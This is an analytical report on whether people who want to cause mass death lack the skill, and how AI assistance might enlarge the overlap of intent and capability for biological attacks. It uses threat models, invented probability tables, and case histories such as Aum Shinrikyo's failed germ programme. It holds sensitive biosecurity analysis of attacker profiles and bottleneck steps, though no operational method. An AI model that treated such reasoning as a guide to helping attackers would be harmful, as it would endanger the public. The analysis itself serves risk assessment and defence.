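# Intent and Technical Skill Among People Who Might Attempt Mass Killing, and What AI Assistance Changes

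## The argument that the willing lack skill and the skilled lack the will

Killing a very large number of people requires both the wish to do it and the means. A common view holds that people who want to cause mass death mostly lack the skill, and that people with the skill mostly have no wish to. This is one explanation for why biological attacks are so rare. In recent years the view has also become an argument about artificial intelligence (AI), because a system that gives technical help to anyone who asks might provide the skill that people who want to cause mass death have lacked.

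The argument tries to explain why biological attacks have been rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the AI news site Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

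In this report, mass-harm intent means a settled wish to kill or injure a very large number of people. Capability means the skill, knowledge, money and access needed to carry out a given attack.

### From Joy's warning to Amodei's argument

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set out an early version of the worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*. In the twentieth century, building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy thought the twenty-first century's genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Organisms also copy themselves, so a small release could grow into a large one, whereas a bomb goes off once. Joy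 foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

An aside in Joy's essay comes closest to the later argument. Joy had read a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. It reminded him of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, takes revenge with a contagious disease. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. He treated it as luck that a man with the intent to kill had trained in mathematics instead of biology, and he gave no reason why molecular biologists should be less murderous than mathematicians.

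Knowledge of biology spread after 2000, but the attacks did not follow. Terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons of this class in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a historical review in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. *World at Risk*, the December 2008 report of the US Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had scientific expertise and ample money and still failed to carry out a mass-casualty attack. The report concluded that the United States should worry less about terrorists becoming biologists and far more "that biologists will become terrorists" (reprinted in The Register, 2008).

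In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, reversed this advice in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His argument starts from Joy and runs roughly as follows.

1. Large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability.
2. At present only a small set of highly trained people have the ability to release a plague.
3. Such a person is probably a resourceful PhD in molecular biology with a stable, disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. Ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated".
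4. Elsewhere in the population there are people, potentially many, who do want to kill but lack the discipline or skill.
5. A sufficiently capable AI system could walk such a person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps somebody fix a computer.
6. The number of people with both motive and ability therefore grows, and sooner or later one of them acts.

The third step relies on two mechanisms. Long training screens people, because someone impulsive or unstable is less likely to finish a doctorate. It also gives them something to lose, since a successful scientist who turns to murder throws away a career. Someone who borrowed the ability from a machine would not have been screened and would not have gained a career to lose. This is why Amodei thinks AI would break the link between ability and motive, whereas a better textbook would only weaken it.

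He hedges in several places. He writes that skilled killers do exist, and names Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible. His concern is the total risk across millions of people and several years, since a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He offers no data for the third step, only a plausible portrait of a typical virologist, which he rightly qualifies with "may".

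### Threat as capability times intent

Security analysts paired motive with ability long before anyone worried about AI. The political scientist J. David Singer gave the pairing its best-known form in a 1958 paper on the Cold War arms race:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer was describing an existing habit of pairing capability with intent. Vandepeer (*Rethinking Threat*, doctoral thesis, University of Adelaide, 2011) traces the two factors through British intelligence papers of 1947 and a CIA estimate of 1948, and finds that a 1936 army intelligence manual weighed one against the other. The US National Security Act still defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign powers and terrorists. MI5's *Threat Levels* lists terrorist capability and terrorist intentions as separate factors behind the UK's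 national threat level, along with the available intelligence and the likely timescale.

Because the formula multiplies intent by capability, no amount of intent can make up for a complete lack of capability. As the political scientist Richard Betts puts it, in a line that Vandepeer quotes, if either factor is zero the threat is zero. A threat can therefore be ended by removing either one. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, notes that Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations, whereas the Cold War threat ended when the Soviet Union fell and the intent went with it. The argument about skill and will has the same structure. The angry loner poses almost no biological threat because he has almost no capability, and the virologist poses almost none because she has almost no intent.

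Singer's formula was made for states, though, and Vandepeer argues that it is too simple for attackers who belong to no state and whom analysts often cannot clearly identify. AI misuse makes the problem harder. An analyst assessing the Soviet Union had one named opponent with one arsenal, while an AI company has a vast number of users, nearly all harmless, and no list of the dangerous ones. Estimating the threat from such a population requires multiplying capability by intent for each person and adding up the results. Multiplying average capability by average intent and then by the number of people gives the same total only if capability and intent are uncorrelated. This shortcut overstates the threat if capable people are less inclined to kill than others, and understates it if they are more inclined. The analyst therefore needs the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination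 of intent and capability occurs in the same person.

### Three claims that travel together

Amodei, like most people who make this argument, conflates three claims about how intent and capability are distributed. The first is that very few people have both the intent to cause mass harm and the capability to act on it. The second is that intent is rarer among capable people than among everyone else. The third is that AI will increase the number of people who have both. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, as some simple arithmetic shows.

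Suppose that in a country of 10 million adults, 1,000 could release a dangerous pathogen and 100 have mass-harm intent. If the two traits are independent, each of the 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of being capable, so the expected number of people with both is 0.01, or about one person across a hundred such countries. The overlap is tiny because both traits are rare, without any negative correlation between them. If capable people were half as likely as others to have the intent, the expected number would fall to 0.005, and if they were ten times as likely, it would rise to about 0.1. In each case, an observer would most likely find nobody with both traits. The scarcity of biological attacks is therefore decent evidence that the overlap is small but very weak evidence about the sign of the correlation.

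AI assistance could increase the number of people with both intent and skill even if the two are not negatively correlated. Suppose it raises the number of capable people from 1,000 to 100,000, with the added people drawn at random from the population. If intent and skill were uncorrelated at the start, the expected number of people with both rises from 0.01 to 1, a hundredfold increase. If capable people were half as likely to have the intent, it rises from 0.005 to about 1, a two-hundredfold increase. The negative correlation makes the increase look larger because the starting number is lower. The final number is nearly the same in both cases, since it depends on how many people have the intent and how many of those AI makes capable.

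The assumption that newly capable people are "drawn at random" may not hold. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were still more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, reasoning that a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI help is likelier to succeed than an untrained person with the same help. If they are right, and AI mainly helps people who already have most of the necessary skill, then the newly capable are graduate students and laboratory scientists, who have the training and prospects that supposedly make experts safe. A negative correlation between skill and intent would then still protect the public, and its size would matter a great deal. If AI instead mainly helps people with no background, that protection disappears. Amodei expects AI to do some of both, since he adds that existing experts may become able to cause destruction on a larger scale.

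### Wanting to kill many people and wanting to use a virus

Mass-harm intent doesn't imply a particular weapon. A person who has it may think only of guns, a vehicle, or whatever is nearest. Method-specific intent is the decision to pursue one kind of weapon, such as a virus, rather than whatever is at hand. Step 3 of Amodei's argument, about the contented virologist, concerns mass-harm intent. Step 6 also requires method-specific intent, because expert help with virology is no use to someone set on a shooting.

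Transformer describes the average US mass shooter as a lone white man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources, and says it is unclear whether he would choose a bioweapon over bullets if he had the chance. Amodei suggests that a wish to kill as many people as possible is enough to draw someone towards biology, though he also treats the reluctance of violent people to use such tools as the best objection to his case. His suggestion is reasonable for someone who cares only about the number of dead, but many killers also care about who dies or about being present, and a contagious disease is poorly suited to those aims.

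The distinction changes the calculation. If one in fifty people with mass-harm intent would ever settle on a pathogen, only two of the 100 in the invented country would do so, and the overlap after AI falls from 1 to 0.02. Skill may also shape the choice of method. A biologist who came to want mass death would already know what a pathogen can do, while a loner would have to think of using one and stick with the idea. Skill could therefore be negatively correlated with mass-harm intent but, among people who have that intent, positively correlated with the intent to use biology.

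### Base rate, uplift and actor profile

A base rate is how often something occurs in a defined population over a defined time, and it is the starting point for judging how likely a particular case is. For biological attacks, the natural population is people with the relevant training. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, Transformer reports, and attacks by any of them are extremely rare, so the base rate of attacks is very low. But that rate leaves out scientists who wanted to kill thousands and gave up or failed unnoticed, so the base rate of intent among scientists could be a good deal higher.

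Uplift is how much AI help increases a person's chance of success beyond what other tools, such as the internet, already provide. If four in ten people can fix a dripping tap with the help of online videos, and six in ten can do it with a chatbot that answers their questions as they go, the chatbot's uplift is two in ten. The comparison with videos is essential because many people who succeed with the chatbot would have succeeded without it. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. A doubling is alarming if the original chance was one in ten, but much less so if it was one in a million.

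An actor profile is a description of the hypothetical attacker that an assessment assumes. Bicycle lock makers use something similar when they test a lock against a thief with bolt cutters and five minutes. The same lock may fail against a thief with a power saw, so buyers need to know which thief the maker had in mind to interpret the result. In AI assessments, the profile usually covers skill and resources. For example, Anthropic believes its models are nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon. This profile specifies the person's education but not how common the wish to kill is among such people or how long they would persist.

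### Which evidence bears on which claim

Counts of past attacks and plots are imperfect evidence on whether few people have both the will and the skill, because a low count has several possible causes. Batalis told Transformer that with so few cases, it is hard to say whether people are stopped by a lack of knowledge or by something else. A lack of interest in the weapon would produce just as few cases, and AI help would then change much less.

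Testing the claim of a negative correlation requires estimates of how common the intent to cause mass harm is among people with the relevant training and among people without it. Case histories of skilled attackers show that some trained people have this intent, and can show what drove them, but they cannot show that it is rarer among the trained than among others. Data on the education of known terrorists can mislead because of a selection effect. If only able people succeed, those who succeed will look able whatever the correlation, as Amodei points out in a footnote. Surveys, criminal records and reports of threats by scientists come closer to a test, provided that there are matching figures for everyone else.

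Controlled trials that give some novices AI help and others only the internet measure uplift, so they bear directly on the claim that AI will enlarge the overlap between the willing and the skilled. But the volunteers don't intend to kill anyone, and the results don't show how many real people would try. Estimating that requires records of what violent people ask AI systems to do and studies of how many people abandon a harmful plan when it becomes slow or difficult. Expert forecasts bear on all three claims but are the hardest to interpret, because a single estimate of the chance of an attack combines the forecaster's guesses about intent, skill and uplift.

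## How risk depends on the overlap between intent and skill

For two traits that a person either has or lacks, the joint distribution consists of four numbers: how many people have both traits, only the first, only the second, and neither. The total for each trait is not enough to work these out. If 30 of 300 pupils are left-handed and 60 play the piano, the number of left-handed pianists could be anything from 0 to 30. If the traits are independent, meaning that left-handed pupils are as likely as other pupils to play the piano, the best guess is 6, because one pupil in five plays the piano and a fifth of 30 is 6.

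### Two rare traits in a million people

In a hypothetical population of one million people, 10 intend mass harm and 1,000 have the skill to carry it out. If the two traits are independent, each of the 10 has a one in 1,000 chance of being skilled, which gives the four numbers below.

| | Has the skill | Lacks the skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants mass harm | 0.01 | 9.99 | 10 |
| Does not | 999.99 | 998,990.01 | 999,990 |
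| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If intent is instead ten times rarer among skilled people than among everyone else, their rate of intent drops from ten in a million to one in a million, and the overlap drops from 0.01 to 0.001. This is the kind of negative correlation Amodei has in mind.

Next, suppose AI raises the number of skilled people from 1,000 to 100,000, and the 99,000 newcomers are a random sample of the people who lacked the skill before. About ten in a million of them want mass harm, so they add about 0.99 people to the overlap, however common that intent is among the original 1,000.

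| Intent among the original experts, compared with others | Overlap before AI | Overlap after AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer | 0.001 | about 1 | about 1,000 times |
| Equally common | 0.01 | 1 | 100 times |
| Ten times commoner | 0.1 | about 1.1 | about 11 times |

If *k* is the rate of intent among the original experts divided by the rate among everyone else, and AI multiplies the number of skilled people by *m*, then the number of people with both intent and skill grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)/*k*. When intent and skill have a strong negative correlation, *k* is small and this factor is large.

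A negative correlation therefore lowers the risk today and raises the proportional effect of uplift, while the amount that AI adds stays close to 0.99 people in every row. Two people who expect AI to multiply the danger by eleven and by a thousand may be describing almost the same future. The added amount is a better guide than the multiple to how much protection is worth buying.

After AI, each of the ten willing people has a one in ten chance of being skilled, so the chance that at least one of them is skilled is about 65%. The risk then depends mostly on whether ten is the right number of willing people, and opinions on that differ widely. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the past rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits and holds that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a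 catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The expected overlap after AI would be 10 people if 100 in the million were willing, and 0.1 if only one were.

### When the newcomers are not like the experts

The example treats a willing newcomer with an AI system as being as capable as a willing expert, which overstates the newcomer's ability.

The first is persistence. Finishing a doctorate shows that a person can work at something difficult for years, and newcomers haven't shown this. Suppose every willing expert would see an attack through but only one in ten willing newcomers would. Call the newcomers' share the perseverance rate. The newcomers then contribute 0.099 people who would carry on, and in the case where experts are ten times less inclined to kill, the overlap rises from 0.001 to 0.1, a hundredfold increase instead of a thousandfold one.

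The second discount is for competence, since AI may raise skill only partway. If a willing expert succeeds one time in five and a willing newcomer with AI help one time in fifty, the newcomers' contribution falls by another factor of ten relative to the experts'. With both discounts, the expected number of successful attackers rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0022, an elevenfold increase. If intent and skill were initially independent, the number would only double, from 0.002 to 0.004. The correlation between intent and skill, which hardly affected the final total in the simple example, now changes it by nearly a factor of two, because the experts again account for a good part of the risk.

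The newcomers may also not be a random sample of the population. Suppose AI helps only 9,000 people who already have related training, and that long study has screened out willing people among them as thoroughly as it did among the experts. At one willing person per million, they raise the overlap from 0.001 to 0.01. If the same 9,000 had come from the general population, the overlap would have risen to 0.09.

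Biologists who want mass death may also be likelier than others to choose a pathogen. Suppose that half of the willing experts would choose a virus, against one in fifty of the other willing people. Experts are still a tenth as likely as other people to want mass death, but those who do are 25 times as likely to choose a virus, so experts are two and a half times as likely to want to cause mass death with a virus. When AI adds the 99,000 newcomers, the overlap for viruses rises from 0.0005 to about 0.02, a fortyfold increase. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a risk model from the research institute GovAI, assumes a positive link of this sort, with biology PhDs likelier than other people to try to make a virus. Righetti and Amodei can both be right, because Righetti is describing attempts with a particular weapon and Amodei is describing the wish to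 kill on a large scale.

### Why successful attackers look skilled

Nobody can observe the whole table. What investigators see are the people who carried out attacks, and those people are a distorted sample.

In a hypothetical population where one person in ten is skilled, 1,000 people intend mass harm, and 50 of them are skilled. If intent and skill were independent, 100 would be skilled, so intent is roughly half as common among skilled people as among others. If the skilled people succeed 20% of the time and the others 0.5% of the time, the 50 skilled people carry out 10 successful attacks on average, and the 950 others carry out 4.75. About two thirds of successful attackers are therefore skilled, although only 5% of the people with intent are.

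The distortion comes from the ratio of skilled to unskilled attackers' success rates. Among people with intent, the unskilled outnumber the skilled 19 to one, but each skilled person is 40 times as likely to succeed, so the skilled outnumber the unskilled by about two to one among the successes. The ratio of success rates is likely to be larger for harder attacks, which would make successful attackers look more skilled, whatever the correlation between skill and intent in the population.

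Amodei uses this effect in a footnote to explain how intent and skill can be negatively correlated even though many terrorists are fairly well educated. He predicts that once AI removes the limits on ability, a substantial number of motivated but less able people would begin to attack, as already happens with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

The example illustrates his prediction. If AI raises the success rate of the unskilled from 0.5% to 5%, they produce 47.5 successful attacks, while the skilled, whose rate stays at 20%, still produce 10. The skilled share of successful attackers falls from two thirds to about one sixth, even though the same people want to kill.

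The footnote removes an objection but provides no evidence for a negative correlation. If intent were instead about twice as common among the skilled, so that 200 of the 1,000 were skilled, skilled people would account for about 91% of successful attacks, compared with 68% before. There are too few successful biological attacks on record to tell these two cases apart. Distinguishing them would require data on people who tried and failed, or who wanted to attack and never started.

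Data on failures are also distorted, often in the opposite direction. Amodei remarks that skilled killers are often hard to catch, and that Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. If police arrest 40% of the unskilled people in the example before they act and only 10% of the skilled, they arrest 380 unskilled people and 5 skilled ones. Skilled people in this population are then about 1% of those arrested early, 5% of those with intent and 68% of those who succeed. Researchers who study foiled plots and researchers who study completed attacks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether killers are skilled.

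### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The discussion so far has treated skill as something an attacker either has or lacks. Real attackers range from a lone hobbyist to a government laboratory, and an attack takes several steps, each of which can fail. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) modelled this range to compare the biological risk from the many poorly resourced actors with the risk from the few powerful ones.

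In this model, an event is the last link of a chain that begins with an actor's intent. The model relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that an actor's chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, so weak actors nearly always fail, strong ones nearly always succeed, and the chance climbs steeply in between. The second is that the number of actors follows a power law. Each time power increases by a given factor, the number of actors falls by a constant proportion, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. If an actor passes each step with probability *s*, and the steps are independent, the chance of passing all *N* of them is *s*ᴺ.

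To illustrate the consequences with invented numbers, suppose 10 governments pass each step 90% of the time, 1,000 trained teams pass 50% of the time, and a million individuals pass 10% of the time. If all of them tried, the expected number of successes would be as follows.

| Steps in the chain | 10 governments | 1,000 trained teams | 1,000,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0001 |
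| 5 | 5.9 | 31 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 125 | 1,000 |

When an attack requires ten steps, the most likely perpetrator is a government, even though individuals outnumber governments by 100,000 to one. When it requires five, the most likely perpetrator is a trained team, and when it requires three, an individual. This matches the central result of *Who Should We Fear More*, that the perpetrator of an event would probably be powerful, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

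Because the chances of passing each step multiply, AI help with all of them could have a very large effect. If it raised an individual's chance of passing each of the ten steps from 10% to 30%, the expected number of successes among the million would rise from 0.0001 to about 6, a 59,049-fold increase. This result depends heavily on the steps being independent. An AI system that gives bad advice at one step may well give bad advice at another, and a person who lacks patience will lack it throughout.

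Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. Suppose someone completes each of four steps 90% of the time and the fifth one time in 10,000. Perfect help with the four easy steps raises the overall chance of success by only about half. Help that makes the fifth step succeed one time in 100 raises it a hundredfold. A test of AI uplift that covers only the easier steps could therefore show large gains even though the person's real chance of success barely changed.

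Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, thinks there is such a step. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that learning how a newly engineered organism will spread in the outside world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. Because the obstacle is a shortage of data about the real environment, he expects neither better biotechnology nor AI to remove it. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could produce a novel agent capable of global catastrophe. If he is right, the willing novice in the earlier examples stays close to harmless in this respect, however good the AI is. But he reached the multiple by reasoning, starting from the absence of empirical data, and his claim covers only novel agents with global effects, not smaller attacks. He also presents Sandberg and Nelson as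 having argued that weak actors make up most of the danger. Their summary is more conditional, and it implies that stronger actors make up most of the danger when the chain of steps is long.

Nelson has since warned against looking only at individuals. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the commentator Mauroni quotes an article she wrote with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Nelson and Hersman complain that work on AI risk concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pays too little attention to states and terrorist groups.

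In this kind of model, intent is a further weight on each class of actor. If everybody tries, governments produce 3.5 expected successes in the ten-step row to the trained teams' one. If governments were a tenth as likely to try, their figure would fall to 0.35 and the teams would become the more likely source. Answering the question in the paper's title therefore requires knowing what share of each class would ever make the attempt, as well as how power is distributed and how it affects success. A power law of resources doesn't estimate that share.

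### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

If AI or some other technology gave everyone the skill, everyone who intended mass harm would be in the overlap, and the correlation between intent and skill would no longer matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds an argument on this limiting case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who only wanted to see what would happen. He calls the most extreme of these actors the apocalyptic residual, meaning those "who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". He says a technology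 creates a Type-1 vulnerability when it is so destructive and so easy to use that, with policing and global governance as weak as they are now, this residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Under this definition, two technologies can be equally dangerous even if far fewer people are able to use one of them, provided each use of it kills more people. If a single act could kill 15% of humankind, one capable member of the residual would be enough. If each act killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 capable members to reach the same total in a world of eight billion.

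The argument depends on the claim that the residual is never empty. In their Aeon essay *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe argue that because people's characters and circumstances are diverse, some fraction of people will choose any given immoral or self-defeating action. In a recorded talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*, Bostrom says that any million people will always include some who would destroy a city if they could.

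It is hard to doubt that the residual always includes some people when the group is all of humanity. Even if only one person in a hundred million belonged to it, there would be 80 of them. The same can't be assumed of a million people, who would include 0.01 of them on average at that rate, or of the world's few thousand most capable virologists. "Always some" is a safe assumption only when the number of people with access is large enough given how rare the motive is, and nobody has measured how rare it is.

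The thought experiment also removes two obstacles that real attackers face. The imaginary bomb takes an afternoon to build, so an attacker doesn't need to stay committed to killing for a year. It is also the most obvious choice for anyone who wants to destroy a city, so method-specific intent hardly matters. An AI system that guided someone through months of laboratory work might reduce both obstacles but would not remove them.

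Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom pays little attention to who makes up the residual. He warns against treating it as a fixed list of people, because its size and membership change. He proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology create a significant share of its members, and he names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later, despising humankind, invites an alien civilisation to invade. Ćirković offers the story as a scenario, and fiction is not usually evidence, but it shows how a highly trained person might come to want mass harm because of events that no course of study could screen for. It also suggests that the rate of intent among skilled people might depend on how their society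 treats them, so a figure measured in one country or decade might not hold in another.

Turnover also affects how many people have mass-harm intent at some point. If ten people in a million have it at any moment and each keeps it for a year, a hundred will have had it over a decade, compared with ten if the same people keep it throughout. When intent is short-lived, more people have it at some point, but each has less time to act on it, which favours quick methods over slow ones.

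### Small yearly rates in large populations

A risk that is negligible for one person in one year can become a near certainty across many people and many years. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, modelled this while trying to explain why astronomers have found no other technical civilisations. His model, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), has two parameters, the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation (*E*) and the chance per year that each one will do so (*P*).

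Each of them refrains in a given year with probability 1 − *P*. Over *y* years there are *E* × *y* separate chances for something to go wrong, so the probability that civilisation survives is

(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, which is very close to 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years when *P* is small. The median then depends only on the product of *E* and *P*, so having ten times as many capable people cuts it by a factor of ten, as does a tenfold rise in each person's yearly chance of acting.

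The table applies the formula to a yearly chance of one in a billion per person, an invented figure.

| People with the ability | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | about 70,000 years |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | about 700 years |
| 100 million | about 10% | 63% | about 7 years |

This reasoning is behind Amodei's worry about risk added up over millions of people and a few years. To keep the ten-year risk at 1% when ten million people have the ability, each person's yearly chance of a successful attack must be no more than one in ten billion. If ten in a million of them want mass harm, at most one in 100,000 of those willing people could succeed each year.

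Sotos estimates *E* from scientific authorship. His search of the PubMed database, covering eight years of articles on genetic techniques, found about 1.56 million author names, roughly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He estimates that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of using them, the risk would reach 1% in about ten years. If a million hospital staff routinely engineered viruses, keeping the risk to 1% over ten years would require a yearly chance per person below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

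Authorship of a paper about genetic techniques is a weak proxy for the ability to end a civilisation, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people were engineering organisms at the time than wrote such papers. His values for *P* are illustrative and not based on data. They also cover every reason for a catastrophe, including ineptitude and faulty design, so *P* is not a rate of murderous intent. The model ends with the first trigger, which never fails, so it describes extinction-scale events better than attacks that a society survives.

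The most important assumption here is that *P* is the same for everybody, which amounts to assuming that intent and skill are independent. For the million people in the first example, with intent ten times rarer among experts, the median wait for an attack is about 70,000 years before AI and about 70 years after, if each willing and capable person has a 1% chance per year of carrying one out. An analyst who measured *P* among today's experts and applied it to the enlarged pool of 100,000 capable people would get 700 years, which is ten times too long. Sotos himself mentions the remedy, which is to divide the population into groups, give each its own *E* and *P*, and add up the products.

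He also considers somebody who learns the skill in order to attack. That person's *P* is 1, and the median survival time falls to zero. He takes this to show that the uniform model is a best case for any given average *P*. But uncertainty about the average itself raises the chance of survival. Suppose there are 10,000 capable people, and their yearly chance of attacking is equally likely to be zero or one in five million. The average is one in ten million, for which the uniform model gives a 50% chance of surviving 700 years. The true chance is about 62%, because there is a 50% chance that none of these people will ever attack. Each decade without an attack should then also lower the estimate of *P* slightly, provided that the technology and the number of people with access have not changed.

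The number of capable people will probably change. Sotos calculates that if it grew by 1% a year, a median wait of 600 years would shrink to about 190. AI could make the number jump within a few years. A long record without attacks would then be weak evidence about the years that follow, since nearly all of it comes from a time when few people had the ability.

The model also treats people as acting independently, but killers often copy one another. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, with no technological change to explain the shift. Copying would not hasten the first biological attack, but it could greatly shorten the wait for the second, because a widely reported attack would show other people with mass-harm intent that the method works.

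## Case histories of skilled people who tried to kill

Amodei's two reasons for expecting trained people to be safe apply at different times of life. Long study can screen out only people who are already unstable or violent as students, while a career can restrain only those who turn violent later. Neither does much to stop a trained person whom others gradually draw into violence. It therefore matters in each known case whether the wish to kill came before or after the training. It also matters how long the wish lasted, how many deaths the attacker sought and where the attempt fell short.

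| Case | Training | When the intent formed | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Members with degrees in chemistry, virology, medicine and physics | After training, inside the cult | About five years | Biological attacks harmed nobody; sarin killed more than 20 |
| Bruce Ivins, US (on the government's account) | Microbiologist | Decades after training | Unknown; the attacks took weeks | Five dead |
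| Theodore Kaczynski, US | Doctorate in mathematics | During training | Almost 30 years | Three dead |
| Doctor arrested in Gujarat, India | Medicine | Unknown | Unknown | Arrest before any attack |
| Driver of the Delhi car bomb, India | Medicine | Unknown | Unknown | More than ten dead |
| Anders Breivik, Norway | No scientific training | Before he had any relevant skill | Years, by his own account | 77 dead |

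### Aum Shinrikyo

Only two efforts by non-state attackers to make and release an airborne biological weapon are known: the anthrax letters of 2001 and the much larger programme of the cult Aum Shinrikyo. The fullest evidence on the cult comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and published by the think tank CNAS (2011). His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

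Aum began in the mid-1980s as a peaceful Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, traces its gradual slide into violence. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during ritual exercises, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, members killed him. Later in 1989 they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The next year Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Asahara had preached that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse, and he now set out to cause it.

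Aum Shinrikyo's scientists were trained before they joined the cult. Masami Tsuchiya, who led its production of the nerve agent sarin, held a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Ikuo Hayashi, a physician, helped release the sarin on the subway. Aum's science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members, and the cult had assets of about a billion dollars. It also tried to recruit soldiers, police officers and employees of technology firms for their skills.

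Probably few of these people would have tried to kill thousands on their own initiative. Bleek reports that about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, while many others who staffed the weapons facilities probably did not know what they were making. Each crime made the next one easier for the inner circle and made leaving harder, since all of them were now criminals. Asahara taught that death could elevate a victim's spirit, and the Senate staff found strong evidence that the cult used mind-altering drugs, sleep deprivation and isolation on recruits. An examiner who assessed Tsuchiya as a student would probably have found no wish to commit mass murder, because he developed that wish later.

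Aum's biological programme failed completely. In 1990 the cult released large quantities of what it believed was botulinum toxin around Tokyo, including near the parliament and an airport, and nobody fell ill. That autumn police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase, and Aum dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. It started again in 1992. That October members travelled to Congo to look for the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, and in 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo, again without harming anyone.

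Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had moved from veterinary studies to doctoral research on viruses, and he lacked practical experience with bacteria. Danzig thought this mattered a great deal. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported him saying that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas trained chemists can follow a familiar procedure. Bleek adds that even if the cult had obtained a dangerous organism, it would probably have failed at a later stage. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this pattern for a weak actor facing a long chain of steps.

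But Aum was also badly run. Its members looked into earthquake machines and plasma guns as well as germs, and they tended to lose interest in a project before solving its technical problems. Bleek thinks the bungling explains about as much of the failure as the difficulty of the task, and a later group might be less inept. If he is right, Aum's failure is weaker evidence for the difficulty of biological weapons than the group's money and its members' degrees suggest.

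The cult's chemists were more successful, and their sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. AP's *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) adds a 14th subway victim, who died in 2020, and reports that Aum killed 27 people in all its attacks. That is a small toll for a group that wanted to start Armageddon. Aum's intent to cause mass harm lasted five years, through arrests and repeated failures, but its commitment to any particular method was weak. Asahara even concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

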